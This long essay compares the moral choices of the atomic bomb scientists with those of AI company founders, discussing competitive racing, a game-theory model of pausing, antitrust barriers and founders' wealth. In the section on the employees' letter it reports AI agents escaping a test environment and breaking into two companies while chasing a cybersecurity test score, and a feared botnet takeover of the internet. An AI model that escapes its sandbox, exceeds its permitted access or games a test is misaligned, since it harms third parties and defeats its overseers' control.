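The scientists disagreed about whether they had been right to support the bomb. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt his one great mistake, according to Global Zero's *Scientists and the Bomb*. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had sat on Franck's committee, defended building the bomb, saying that young people who called it a mistake had not lived through the "terrifying period when we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler". Physics World's *Judging the bomb builders* notes that many scientists who later campaigned against nuclear weapons also had no regrets about the project.

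People can regret an action whether or not it was wrong. A doctor who prescribes the right drug will be sorry if the patient dies of an allergy nobody could have detected, but she has done nothing wrong. Einstein's regret resembles hers, since he wrote his letter on reasonable evidence and took no part in the work at Los Alamos. Wilson's regret is different because he had the facts he needed by May 1945 and regretted not thinking about them.

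The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) spoke at a private screening of *Oppenheimer* for an audience that included many AI workers. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, he urged them to understand the scientists from their own point of view before judging them. He told them about a senior person at an AI company who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, the person said that in the meantime they got a nice house and car.

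Nielsen also warned against defending the project with reasons people found later, such as the peace that nuclear deterrence is supposed to have kept. Most of the scientists gave such reasons little or no weight in their early decisions. The same warning applies to critics who judge the choices of 1940 by Germany's later failure.

Nielsen's examples, which *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer* on the Effective Altruism Forum partly reproduces, include Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who stayed and passed the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thinks both were probably trying to do right at the risk of their lives, but made a terrible error of judgement. They made an irreversible decision on behalf of everyone that nobody had entrusted to them. Rotblat, who shared some of their worries about American intentions, stopped helping, a decision that committed only himself.

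### Verdicts on staying

Those who side with Rotblat think staying was the real failure. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* objects to putting Oppenheimer at the centre of the story, and reports Rotblat's belief that it would have made a difference if Oppenheimer had spoken up early. Belfield likewise thinks scientists gave up their power too easily in 1945, when threatening to leave might have won them some influence over how the government used the bomb. By that summer, though, they had lost most of their bargaining power.

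The best defence of the scientists who stayed is that the war with Japan was still killing soldiers and civilians in great numbers, and nobody at Los Alamos knew when it would end. A physicist could reasonably hope that one terrible weapon would stop the killing sooner than more months of ordinary bombing and an invasion.

But this was a new purpose, and few people seem to have noticed that they were adopting it. Rotblat told the National Security Archive that the idea of needing the bomb as a deterrent gradually gave way to the idea of needing to use it. Japan was not going to build an atomic bomb. The CERN Courier says it was common knowledge at the time that the country lacked the resources, and calls it remarkable that so few people at the laboratory asked whether they should continue. Bush had already told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan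 in mind rather than Germany. Veterans cited in IEER's *Always the Target* could not recall scientists discussing targets until well into 1945.

A deterrent can succeed without being used, but a bomb meant to end a war has to go off or at least frighten a government into surrender, so whoever builds it for that purpose has to care where it will fall and what warning people will get. A scientist who stayed to help bring peace with Japan, and who pressed for published terms or a demonstration, had a defensible position. Szilard and his co-signers come close to this. Isidor Rabi, who visited and advised but never joined, accepted the bombings as a way to end the war quickly, although he knew that Japan was already beaten. His position was harder to defend because he could not claim that only the bomb could bring victory.

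So the physicists had a duty to decide again whether to continue, though not all of them had to leave when Rotblat did. Most appear not to have reconsidered. They had partial excuses, since they were exhausted, officials withheld the intelligence, and the only man who acted on the change had to lie about his reasons. Rotblat recognised when the work became wrong because he had decided in 1939 what would make it wrong, not because he was braver than the others. Yet forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would not behave in the same way again, because moral ideas "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts".

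### The fact behind each standard

People have judged the atomic scientists by at least seven standards, all of which apply without a declared war. War relaxes three of them, because a government at war may decide more in secret, expose people to more danger and tell them less. The hope of shortening the war with Japan was a reason for staying rather than a standard, and nobody can use it in peacetime.

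| Standard | The fact it rests on | Does it need a war? |
|---|---|---|
| Having a defensive reason | A particular aggressor is likely to do grave harm, and building the technology would help to prevent it | No. It needs an aggressor, whom war makes easier to identify and harder to stop by safer means |
| Public authority | The work endangers or binds everyone, so a body that answers to the public should approve it | No. War can justify telling fewer legislators, but not leaving the public's representatives out |
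| Absence of private gain | People who profit from continuing tend to underrate the danger | No. Money distorts judgement in peacetime as well |
| Checking that the rival is real | The case for building depends on what the rival is doing, which may change | No. War makes the evidence harder to get and mistakes more costly |
| Limits on risk to others | Outsiders may suffer harm that they never agreed to risk | No. War may raise the acceptable risk if it prevents a greater harm to the same people |
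| Candour | People need information to protect themselves, to object or to make a sound decision | No. War excuses silence only where an enemy could use the information |
| Stopping when the reason lapses | The justification covered one threat, and that threat has ended | No. Anyone who continues needs a new reason that is good enough by itself |

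## Competition by choice, from OpenAI's founding to the pauses of 2026

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Some sort of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn "startup-like compensation" if it worked. He added that they would obviously comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." The messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* and *OpenAI Email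 Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce them.

Einstein and Szilard had also feared that somebody else would succeed first, but they warned a president, whereas Altman went to a rich entrepreneur who could help pay for a competing laboratory.

### A rival under the same laws

Altman's email did not explain what was wrong with Google. Musk gave his own explanation in court in April 2026, testifying that he had met Google's co-founder Larry Page in 2015 and thought Page was not taking the risks of AI seriously (Fortune, 2026). He said Page predicted utopia and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital beings of the future. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that remark. In emails quoted by Tom's Hardware, he had written that a win for Google's DeepMind laboratory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world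 philosophy".

The founders therefore had a named rival, which they accused of carelessness and of wanting to rule, but the evidence for both charges was thin. Page's remark comes from a private conversation recalled by a man who was suing the company he had helped to found. Nothing in DeepMind's record resembled the invasions that had persuaded Rotblat to work on a bomb. If Page was careless, competition from a second company might only make him hurry.

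Google was an American company and DeepMind was in London, so courts and legislators in two friendly democracies had power over them. Those legislators had passed almost no law specifically for advanced AI, and passing a good one might have taken years. But the founders of OpenAI could have campaigned for such a law before deciding that a rival laboratory was the only option. In his email, Altman promises to support regulation but does not consider it as an alternative to building AI.

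By September 2017, OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another. Co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the company structure they were negotiating could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of what people can do). They agreed with him that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and wrote that this was why it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk's closest colleagues did not think he had explained why he could be trusted with that power more than the people he wanted to keep it from, as anyone who enters a race for that reason has to do.

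Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused competitor. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the founders as facing two bad options. Not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast would be reckless. They hoped to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

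This is a better reason than Altman's because it does not depend on Google being wicked, but it holds only if Anthropic's rivals copy its precautions more than they react to its speed. Some copying has happened. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But after years of competition on safety, Amodei made that promise in an essay arguing that the whole industry was now moving too fast for its safety work to keep up.

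Each new entrant also gave the others a reason to hurry. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, reports that critics accused OpenAI of creating an arms race with its rapid releases, and that Microsoft described its own rush to release a chatbot as "frantic". In an open letter in March 2023, Musk and other signatories asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He started xAI the same year. He has said if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, he might as well try to be first.

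The Manhattan Project was secret, so it did not give German physicists a reason to hurry in this way, although spies' reports did give Stalin one. Belfield pointed out that the American scientists ended up racing a German programme that had already given up. AI companies can see each other's products, so they are not making that mistake. But their founders helped create the competition they now cite as a reason for continuing.

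### Two companies that would both rather slow down

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to be the first to do so. Suppose two equally capable companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or to slow down. Being first is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A company that races alone is sure to be first unless there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both slow down, 10% if one races and 15% if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize and causes each company a further loss, whose size depends on how much its leader minds it.

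If both companies race and the loss is 100, each has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of winning the prize, for an expected gain of 42.5. Subtracting 15% of the loss leaves 27.5. The other results are calculated the same way.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Both slow down | Both race | Race while the rival slows | Slow while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 27.5 | 80 | −10 |
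| 500 | 50 | −32.5 | 40 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | −107.5 | −10 | −100 |

When the loss is 100, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 80 by racing and 50 by slowing. If B races, A gets 27.5 by racing and loses 10 by slowing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 27.5 each, though each would have got 50 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

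If the loss is 500, A now prefers to slow down if B does, because 50 is better than 40, and races only if it expects B to race. Neither company wants to cheat, but each is afraid the other will. If the loss is 1,000, A should slow down even if B races. A will probably lose the race, but racing would add five percentage points to the risk of a loss ten times as large as the gain from winning.

The 15% comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models two states competing to build AI far more capable than people. It distinguishes four situations: both states race, both would pause if they trusted each other, both pause regardless, or the state in front pauses and the one behind sprints to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning is worth less, or when neither side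 is sure the technology is possible. The model cannot show which situation AI companies are in, because that depends on how much each company's leader fears a catastrophe and what he expects the others to do.

A leader who says AI could kill everyone is inconsistent if he treats that as no worse than losing a market. But an executive who counts only the shareholders' losses will stay near the top row even if he believes the most frightening estimates, because a company can lose no more than everything it has. If he counts everyone's losses, he belongs in one of the lower rows.

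Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry's situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the first row. Anthropic's stated position fits the second row better. In June 2026 the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). A company in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome its rivals' pause and keep racing. If Anthropic meant what it wrote, it needs reliable information about its rivals more than it needs a threat of punishment.

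Companies wrote about this problem long before 2026. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her coauthors argued that competition could stop companies from developing AI responsibly even if all of them would gain by doing so. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, a shared benefit from cooperating, little harm from cooperating when others cheat, little advantage from cheating, and a shared loss if everyone cheats. A common government can improve most of these conditions.

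### What a law or a contract could change

A fine of 40 for racing would change the choice in the top row. Racing alone would then bring A 40 instead of 80, less than the 50 from slowing down together. If the rival raced anyway, A would lose 12.5 by racing and 10 by slowing. Slowing would be better whatever the rival did, so neither company would need to trust the other.

A contract could have the same effect without a regulator if it required a company that raced to pay its rival 40. Racing alone would again bring 40. A company that slowed while its rival raced would end up with 30 after collecting the damages, which is more than the 27.5 it would get by racing too, when the two debts would cancel out. Someone would still have to inspect both companies, and a court would have to enforce payment. Britain and Germany could not have made such a bargain in 1940, because no court could have enforced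 it against Hitler.

Contracts between AI companies have a different problem, which is that they could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause this way. Even a court willing to consider reasons might reject safety as one, as the Supreme Court did when an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies could face years of litigation and triple damages.

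Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and the others would stop work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because there is no agreement. The risk grows as companies add the commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work. A law requiring every company to stop at a given danger level would largely remove this risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

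Altman raised the legal problem in his October 2026 interview with *Vanity Fair*. The interviewer asked whether he would press a big red button that let him and all his competitors pause and make their systems safe. According to Noonan's column in Mint, the only fully clear part of his answer was "We'll need things like antitrust exemptions". She took this as proof that he was a "lawyered-up billionaire" rather than a visionary. Her criticism is unfair on the legal point, because an executive who agreed to a pause with his rivals could expose his company to legal action.

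But he was asked whether he would press the button, and the law doesn't determine that. He could have said yes, on the condition that the pause was legal. Companies also don't need an exemption to stop individually or to ask Congress to stop all of them.

A broad exemption is good reason for wariness. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that slowing the frontier would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers. Both dangers are real, since companies allowed to discuss their research speed could also agree to keep prices high. Felstead wants safety cooperation to be legal, but he too opposes a general exemption and prefers a narrow one with conditions. A statute would be better still, because the companies would not write their own terms.

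### Whether one company's exit changes anything

AI leaders usually reply that a company that stops alone achieves very little. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the chance to deliberate. It also warned that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Foreign competitors would carry on too. Bauschard (2026, *The Race to What?*) thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

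Saying that leaving "would change very little" is a poor defence for a leader who believes a catastrophe could kill everyone. If one company's exit cut the risk of killing eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives on average. Few commercial benefits could outweigh that. A leader who stays has to argue that leaving would make no difference at all or would make things worse.

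Leaving might well make things worse if a more reckless company took the lead, but a company's own opinion is weak evidence that it would. As Felstead notes, each laboratory may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should continue. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful, and the rest would be continuing because of a mistaken belief.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the race to the top, in which Anthropic says its presence changes how other companies treat safety. If its rivals watch it closely enough to copy its precautions, they probably watch its speed as well. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. If so, a slowdown by either would relieve some of the pressure on the other. The effect might be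 small, and a third company might catch up, but the leaders have not shown that there would be no effect.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They had been trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

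The signers warned that AI research might soon be automated and outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The commentator thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers were asking for preparations for a slowdown, not for one to begin.

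Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Amodei signed it, as did several Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A rough count from the evening of its launch, with company sizes taken from LinkedIn, found 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The signers included many of the most senior researchers.

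Some signers went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that since no one was willing to stop alone, everyone had to coordinate. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thought the statement was too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and that nobody would keep a bridge open if engineers disagreed about it like that.

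Szilard and his fellow signers in 1945 petitioned the president about a decision only the government could make. The signers of 2026 were also right that they needed the government for an international slowdown. But Amodei runs one of the companies whose pace worried them, so he could have done part of what he was asking for on his own.

He went further in his September essay, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had come to this view because AI was advancing much faster now that it was helping to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

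Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered them. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let others confirm it, not to stop training them.

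He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Most of the physicists at Los Alamos did not reconsider their work when the facts changed, and Amodei deserves credit for doing so in public. His explanation also implies that any slowdown should be judged by whether companies use the time for safety research.

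But the only step Anthropic committed to alone was admitting the evaluators, which it could do without slowing down. Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits themselves depend on agreement across the industry. Karpf adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. A company in the lead may want everyone to slow down because it is afraid or because it would keep its lead. A better test of Amodei's motives is whether he would accept limits that made Anthropic lose its lead. He presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

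The evaluators may still be valuable, because no company can trust a joint slowdown that nobody verifies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission can report what he finds but cannot make the company stop.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. His refusal strengthens the companies' claim that they could not rely on a law in 2026, but it is not a reason to go at full speed while they campaign for one.

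### What an executive can stop

Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI paused without a treaty, an antitrust exemption or a promise from Anthropic. This shows that competition had not made stopping impossible, though not that a company could stop for years.

A chief executive can order a company to stop training a model, keep a finished model from the public or move researchers from capabilities to safety. No physicist at Los Alamos had that power. Rotblat could withdraw only his own labour, and the work went on without him. Even Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, could not have ended the project, because the Army controlled the factories, the money and the finished bombs.

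Keeping a model from the public is often the easiest of these. After Amodei's essay, Musk remarked that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. This would help against misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which came from an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing. If a system can do harm before release, the company also has to be willing to stop training or testing it.

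An executive's power has limits. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although he soon returned. Investors can press for faster growth, and researchers who dislike a pause can move to a competitor. But these pressures are less like a draft order than they may seem, because founders choose their investors and help write their companies' rules, whereas the soldier at Los Alamos had not chosen the Army. Someone who helped create a pressure has a weaker excuse for giving in to it, especially if others warned him in time. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2017 that they did not see the ability to leave as their greatest power, because a company close to AGI would matter much more than any one person in it.

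Umoh borrows a distinction from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people in a failing institution can leave it ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). An employee who fears AI faces roughly the choice that Rotblat faced. An executive, as Umoh observes, must decide whether to slow down. If he resigns, he may hand his power to someone less worried, so leaving is not necessarily better than staying. But if he stays because he can make the company safer, he has to use his authority to do that, even when it hurts the company.

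How much an executive must do alone depends on the kind of risk. When a company's own system breaks into other people's computers, the company can prevent a repetition by stopping the tests until it has better controls. Its rivals' recklessness does not justify continuing, just as a haulier's competitors do not justify his sending out lorries with bad brakes by doing the same. One company can only partly reduce the danger from the speed of the whole industry, however, and may lose its influence by trying. The executive can reasonably ask others to join him in reducing that danger, but he should press for a binding law, submit to inspection and accept some loss of position before he claims that he had no choice.

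A chief executive can also decide in advance what would make him stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Outlook India describes it, requires more safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Anthropic has written that a credible joint pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Any company could publish these terms for its own pause with little antitrust risk. Rotblat set himself such a condition in 1939 and acted on it five years later, but he had to hide his reasons from his colleagues. A chief executive can announce his condition beforehand, so that employees, regulators and rivals will know if he breaks it.

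## Private profit and promised benefit, 2015–2026

In 2015 Altman planned a nonprofit that would pay its researchers as a start-up would, but this was hard to carry out because a nonprofit has no shares to give them. OpenAI has since changed its legal form twice, and both changes gave investors and employees a larger claim on its profits.

### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Musk gave it $38 million, and donors to a nonprofit get no share of its earnings. OpenAI then looked for investors because the cost of advanced AI was rising sharply, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

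In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take investors' money but limited their returns. It announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and that anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Somebody who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. A leaked shareholder table in Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?* values one venture firm's early $30 million investment at $1.3 billion, which is 43 times the original amount but still well short of the limit for the first investors.

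In October 2025, OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors and held about 26% of the shares. OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware, where shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors who neglect the public purpose, but members of the public cannot.

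Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became very rich through these changes. Under questioning by Musk's lawyer in May 2026, he disclosed a stake worth almost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). He had paid nothing for it. Musk's side also used a diary entry from August 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, in which Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026) reports that Brockman testified he had hoped the effort he was putting into OpenAI would be worth something. The jury rejected Musk's case because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether the founders betrayed the nonprofit.

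Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, and his reported salary is about $76,000 a year. Forbes estimates his fortune at $3.3 billion, most of it from other investments, some of which could still profit from OpenAI's growth. He has put hundreds of millions of dollars into Helion, a fusion company, and left its board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. He told *Vanity Fair* that if OpenAI's share price drops, "then it falls". *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) presents his remarks as a promise to put the mission first. Because he holds no shares directly, that promise is easier for him to make than for Brockman. Yet Altman now calls refusing shares a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", perhaps because it leaves people guessing what he gains from his work.

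### Anthropic's shares and pledges

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, and must weigh its shareholders' interests against its purpose, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. The $2 trillion valuation in many headlines, including *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), reflects the price at which trading opened. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares closed at $87.64 two trading days later, which makes the company worth about $1.6 trillion.

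According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, each founder owns between 232 and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. Amodei's 240.6 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Amazon and Google each own more than 5%, and Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* values each stake at over $75 billion. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares in the offering, so the founders kept at least 98% of their combined holding, and most of their wealth depends on the future share price. A one-dollar rise in that price adds about $240 million to the value of Amodei's shares, whereas DuPont's managers, under their one-dollar fee, had nothing to gain from a bigger bomb programme.

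Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that Amodei announced this in January 2026, arguing that people whom AI makes rich have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. But in its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". If Amodei keeps his promise, he will still have about $4 billion, more than Forbes's estimate of Altman's whole fortune.

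Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns and which has no payout schedule. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50%. The charities will therefore get more if the company grows, and a founder who intends to give away $16 billion has both generous and selfish reasons to want a high share price.

The founders can give away money without reducing their control. A single special share, which the seven founders hold through a company they own, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A founder can give away up to 98% of their ordinary shares and keep a say in how that vote is cast. The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect most of its board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable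 Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

Public figures on these companies vary widely in reliability. American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not its part-year figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the annual figures. For OpenAI, which has postponed its share sale, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) describes a funding round that was still incomplete on 1 December.

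| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, which need an audit (Financial Express) |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | The company's own figure in its prospectus (Moran) |
| Anthropic's value at the offering price | About $1.5 trillion | A price that buyers paid, multiplied by all shares and options (Canelakes) |
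| OpenAI's value, March 2026 | $852 billion | A price from a private funding round (Huxiu) |
| OpenAI's value, December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | A target in a press report that names no source, cut from $1.4 trillion after weak interest (EconoTimes) |

Estimates of personal wealth are even less certain. Celebrity Net Worth puts the stake held by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $30 to $35 billion, while Forbes figures reported by Huxiu imply less than $9 billion.

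### Galloway's charge

In *Oppenheimer, Inc* (2026), Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University, accuses a few people of "capturing staggering economic upside while outsourcing the downside risks/harms to the broader public". He asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He finds it "obnoxious and unhelpful" that AI founders discovered AI's dangers after becoming billionaires.

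Criticizing AI company leaders for warning too late is unfair to some of them. Altman was already warning about superhuman AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed. This opens him to a different criticism, because he cannot say he learned of the danger too late.

Galloway's central point about risk is right for a large disaster that most people survive. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against. If an AI system did $3 trillion of damage, its maker would go bankrupt long before paying for all of it, and the victims would bear the rest. A company in that position has too little financial reason to prevent the largest accidents.

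The risk of extinction is different because the founders cannot shift it onto others. They would die too, but they are paid far more than other people for taking it. Galloway also leaves out customers, who benefit from a product they choose to buy, although his essay later praises what AI has done in hospitals.

### Motive, judgement and debt

Critics of AI leaders' wealth often mix three separate claims: that a bad motive makes an act wrong, that money distorts a person's judgement, and that people who profit from a risk owe something to those who bear it.

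The claim about motive is the weakest. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a person's reasons usually affect what his act means and how much we should blame him, but not whether the act was permissible. A pharmacist who sells a sick man the right drug and cares only about the money is colder than one who wants him to recover, but she is still right to sell it. Kant had made the related point that a shopkeeper who gives honest change because honesty is good for business does what duty requires but deserves no moral credit for it.

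Some cases suggest that a motive can make an act wrong. A landlord may turn down a tenant for many reasons, even trivial ones, but not because of the tenant's race. Supporters of the doctrine of double effect hold that intending a death can be wrong where foreseeing it is not. Neither case counts much against an AI leader who wants to be rich, because he does not intend a catastrophe and would make less money if one happened. Scanlon allows that motives help us predict conduct. Brockman's diary is therefore some evidence of how he might choose if money and safety conflicted, though it cannot show that building AI was wrong. If the leader is sincere, the complaint about a bad motive does not apply.

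The claim about judgement is mainly a worry about sincere people, so sincerity doesn't answer it. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested the claim in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the evidence from a real lawsuit in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver, and asked them to predict the judge's award and then negotiate a settlement. Accurate predictions earned a bonus, so the students had a reason to be honest with themselves. Among pairs who knew which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned it afterwards. People seem to read evidence differently when they already know what they stand to gain.

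An AI leader decides whether his company must keep building, whether a model is safe enough and whether a rival would be worse. The evidence on all three is vague, and deciding to continue may be worth billions to him. On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems are safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may be sincere, but he and his co-founders have much influence over what counts as necessary.

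This gives other people a reason to discount his judgement, though it does not prove him wrong, and to want somebody with nothing to gain to decide instead, as courts do when a judge owns shares in one of the parties. Trustees without a financial interest are the right people to ask, if the founders cannot overrule them. Altman's lack of shares partly helps for the same reason. But the physicists at Los Alamos had no shares either, and curiosity and momentum were enough to keep most of them from asking whether to continue after Germany's defeat.

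The claim that profit creates a debt also applies even to leaders who are sincere, because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. If a quarry company's blasting cracks the walls of houses in a nearby village, the law in many countries makes the company pay even if it took every precaution. The company chose the danger and made money from it, while the villagers did neither. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

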